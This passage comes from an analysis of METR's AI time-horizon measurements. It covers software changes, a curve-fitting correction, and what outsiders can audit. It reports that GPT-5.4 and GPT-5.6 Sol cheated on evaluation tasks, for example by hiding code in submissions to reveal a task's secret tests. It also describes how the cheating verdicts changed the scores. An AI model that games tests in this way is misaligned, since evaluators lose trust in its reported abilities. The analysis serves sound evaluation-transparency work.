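| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | Not run | 320 |

(The last figure for Opus 4.5 comes from METR's main estimates.)

The new tasks explain o3's rise. They raised its horizon in both frameworks, while switching to Inspect lowered it by 17% on the old tasks and raised it by 3% on the new ones. METR tested the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on the new tasks in Vivaria before the model was withdrawn, so its framework never changed, but its estimate still fell by 35%.

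METR concludes that the software accounts for a relatively small share of the changes. The evidence supports this for the models in the table's last two columns, but none of them is newer than o3. GPT-5's estimate rose 55%, the most in METR's list, but GPT-5 was in neither comparison, so readers can't tell how much of the rise came from the tasks. Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 34% higher in Inspect. That could be chance, since a task-by-task test of the two frameworks found significant differences only for GPT-4o and o3, which both did better in Vivaria.

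METR suggests that the scaffold it used in Vivaria, including the prompts, somehow suited those two models better. But the scaffold and the framework changed together, so the comparison can't show which was responsible. Running the Vivaria scaffold's prompts and control loop inside Inspect would have helped separate their effects.

The larger suite made some estimates more precise. The upper end of Opus 4.5's confidence interval fell from 4.4 times its estimate to 2.3 times. But some of the extra precision is misleading, because the intervals don't account for uncertainty in task lengths, and the share of long tasks with human timings fell from six of 14 to five of 31.

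### The GPT-5.4 adjustment

GPT-5.4's time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 because reviewers decided that some of its successful runs had involved cheating. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag runs for possible cheating. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the verdicts.

Changing a fairly small number of verdicts can halve a time horizon. Suppose GPT-5.4's curve had a slope of 0.6, about the same as Opus 4.6's. A 13-hour horizon would then imply a 57% success rate on eight-hour tasks, and a 6-hour horizon would imply 46%. To produce the whole change, reviewers would have needed to overturn about one in nine verdicts on eight-hour tasks and a smaller share on one-hour tasks.

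The estimate also depends on how METR treats rejected runs. If 57 of 100 runs succeed at eight-hour tasks, reviewers might reject 11 of the successes. Counting those 11 as failures gives a success rate of 46%, which suggests a horizon below eight hours. Dropping them gives 52%, which suggests a horizon above eight hours. OpenAI describes the 6-hour figure as based only on runs without cheating, which could mean either rule.

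The choice made a large difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted as success. In its own summary, METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. For example, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a task's secret tests. That is clearly cheating, but a strategy may be harder to classify if the instructions don't plainly forbid it.

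OpenAI recommends that readers be able to see which successes an evaluator disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on the decision. The two figures for GPT-5.4 answer only the last of these. The released data should let a reader recompute the final estimate, but none of the columns that Nguyen and Fithian list shows whether a reviewer overturned a run. To check the judgement itself, a reader would need:

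- the verdict on each run before and after review, and the rule for rejected runs, to reproduce both figures;
- the transcripts of the rejected runs and the instructions for those tasks, to judge whether the model cheated;
- a random sample of the remaining successes, to estimate how much cheating the reviewers missed.

METR could publish the first item without revealing anything about a private task. It could also release transcripts of any rejected runs on the 34 public tasks. It would have to share the rest with a reviewer in confidence, because a transcript usually contains the task and much of its solution.

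Such a reviewer should also look at older models. If METR searched for cheating more thoroughly in GPT-5.4's runs than in theirs, the older models' horizons may be too long by comparison, and the graph would understate progress.

The model's developer would also have to agree to some checks. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning, which can help show whether a model knew it was breaking the rules. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the summary METR published.

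### Corrections

METR posted a correction to its analysis on 3 March 2026. Its program was supposed to find the curve that best matched each model's results, but it also penalised steep slopes. Statisticians call this regularization and often use it on purpose, to stop a curve from following random noise too closely. The penalty flattened METR's curves, which lengthened the horizons of strong models and tended to shorten those of weak ones. Removing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

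METR recorded the correction in the dated log on its results page and explained it in the note of 20 March. It did not have to rerun any models, because only the fitting had changed. METR doesn't say in the note who found the mistake, so it is unclear whether publishing the code helped. Readers of the corrected code may still find the penalty, because METR made it about 10,000 times weaker instead of deleting it.

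Figures from before the correction are still in circulation, including the January announcement's 320 minutes for Opus 4.5. METR's results page presents version 1.1 as current, but an FAQ answer there gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, which matches the version 1.0 estimate. Anyone who quotes a horizon should give the version and the date.

In version 1.1, METR also removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40, about a third in total. METR says these tasks were generally confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. Outsiders could not have found most of these faults, because the tasks were private.

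No outsider appears to have publicly reported a bug in METR's repository that changed the estimates. Outsiders have used the data to challenge the assumptions behind them. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and used the results to estimate how difficulty changes with length. They found that difficulty hardly rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

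Their curves predicted results on held-out tasks better than their baseline, a version of METR's method with one slope for all models. The improvement was largest for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of those models' new estimates are outside METR's 95% intervals. The leading models of 2026 have horizons far beyond that range, so the finding matters more for the history of the trend than for current risk.

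### What an outsider can check

| Component | Who can check it | What the check involves |
|---|---|---|
| Curve fitting and trend | Anyone | Refit the public run data with METR's code or another curve |
| Effect of uncertain human times | Anyone | Vary the published task lengths and refit |
| The 34 public tasks | Anyone | Read the instructions and solutions, and run any model that is still available |
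| The other 194 tasks and their scorers | Someone with METR's permission | Read them and try answers whose correct verdict is known |
| Scaffold and prompts behind one estimate | Someone with METR's permission, where they are not public | Compare the run logs with the code |
| Rejected runs, including GPT-5.4's | Someone with METR's permission | Read the transcripts beside the task instructions |
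| A model's private reasoning | Someone with the developer's permission | Look for signs of deliberate cheating |
| Lengths of the 26 long tasks without human timings | Taken on trust | Somebody would have to pay people to attempt them |
| Effect of the new software on GPT-5's estimate | Taken on trust | METR would have to publish a comparison in both frameworks |
| Cheating that reviewers did not flag | Taken on trust | Somebody would have to review a random sample of successes |
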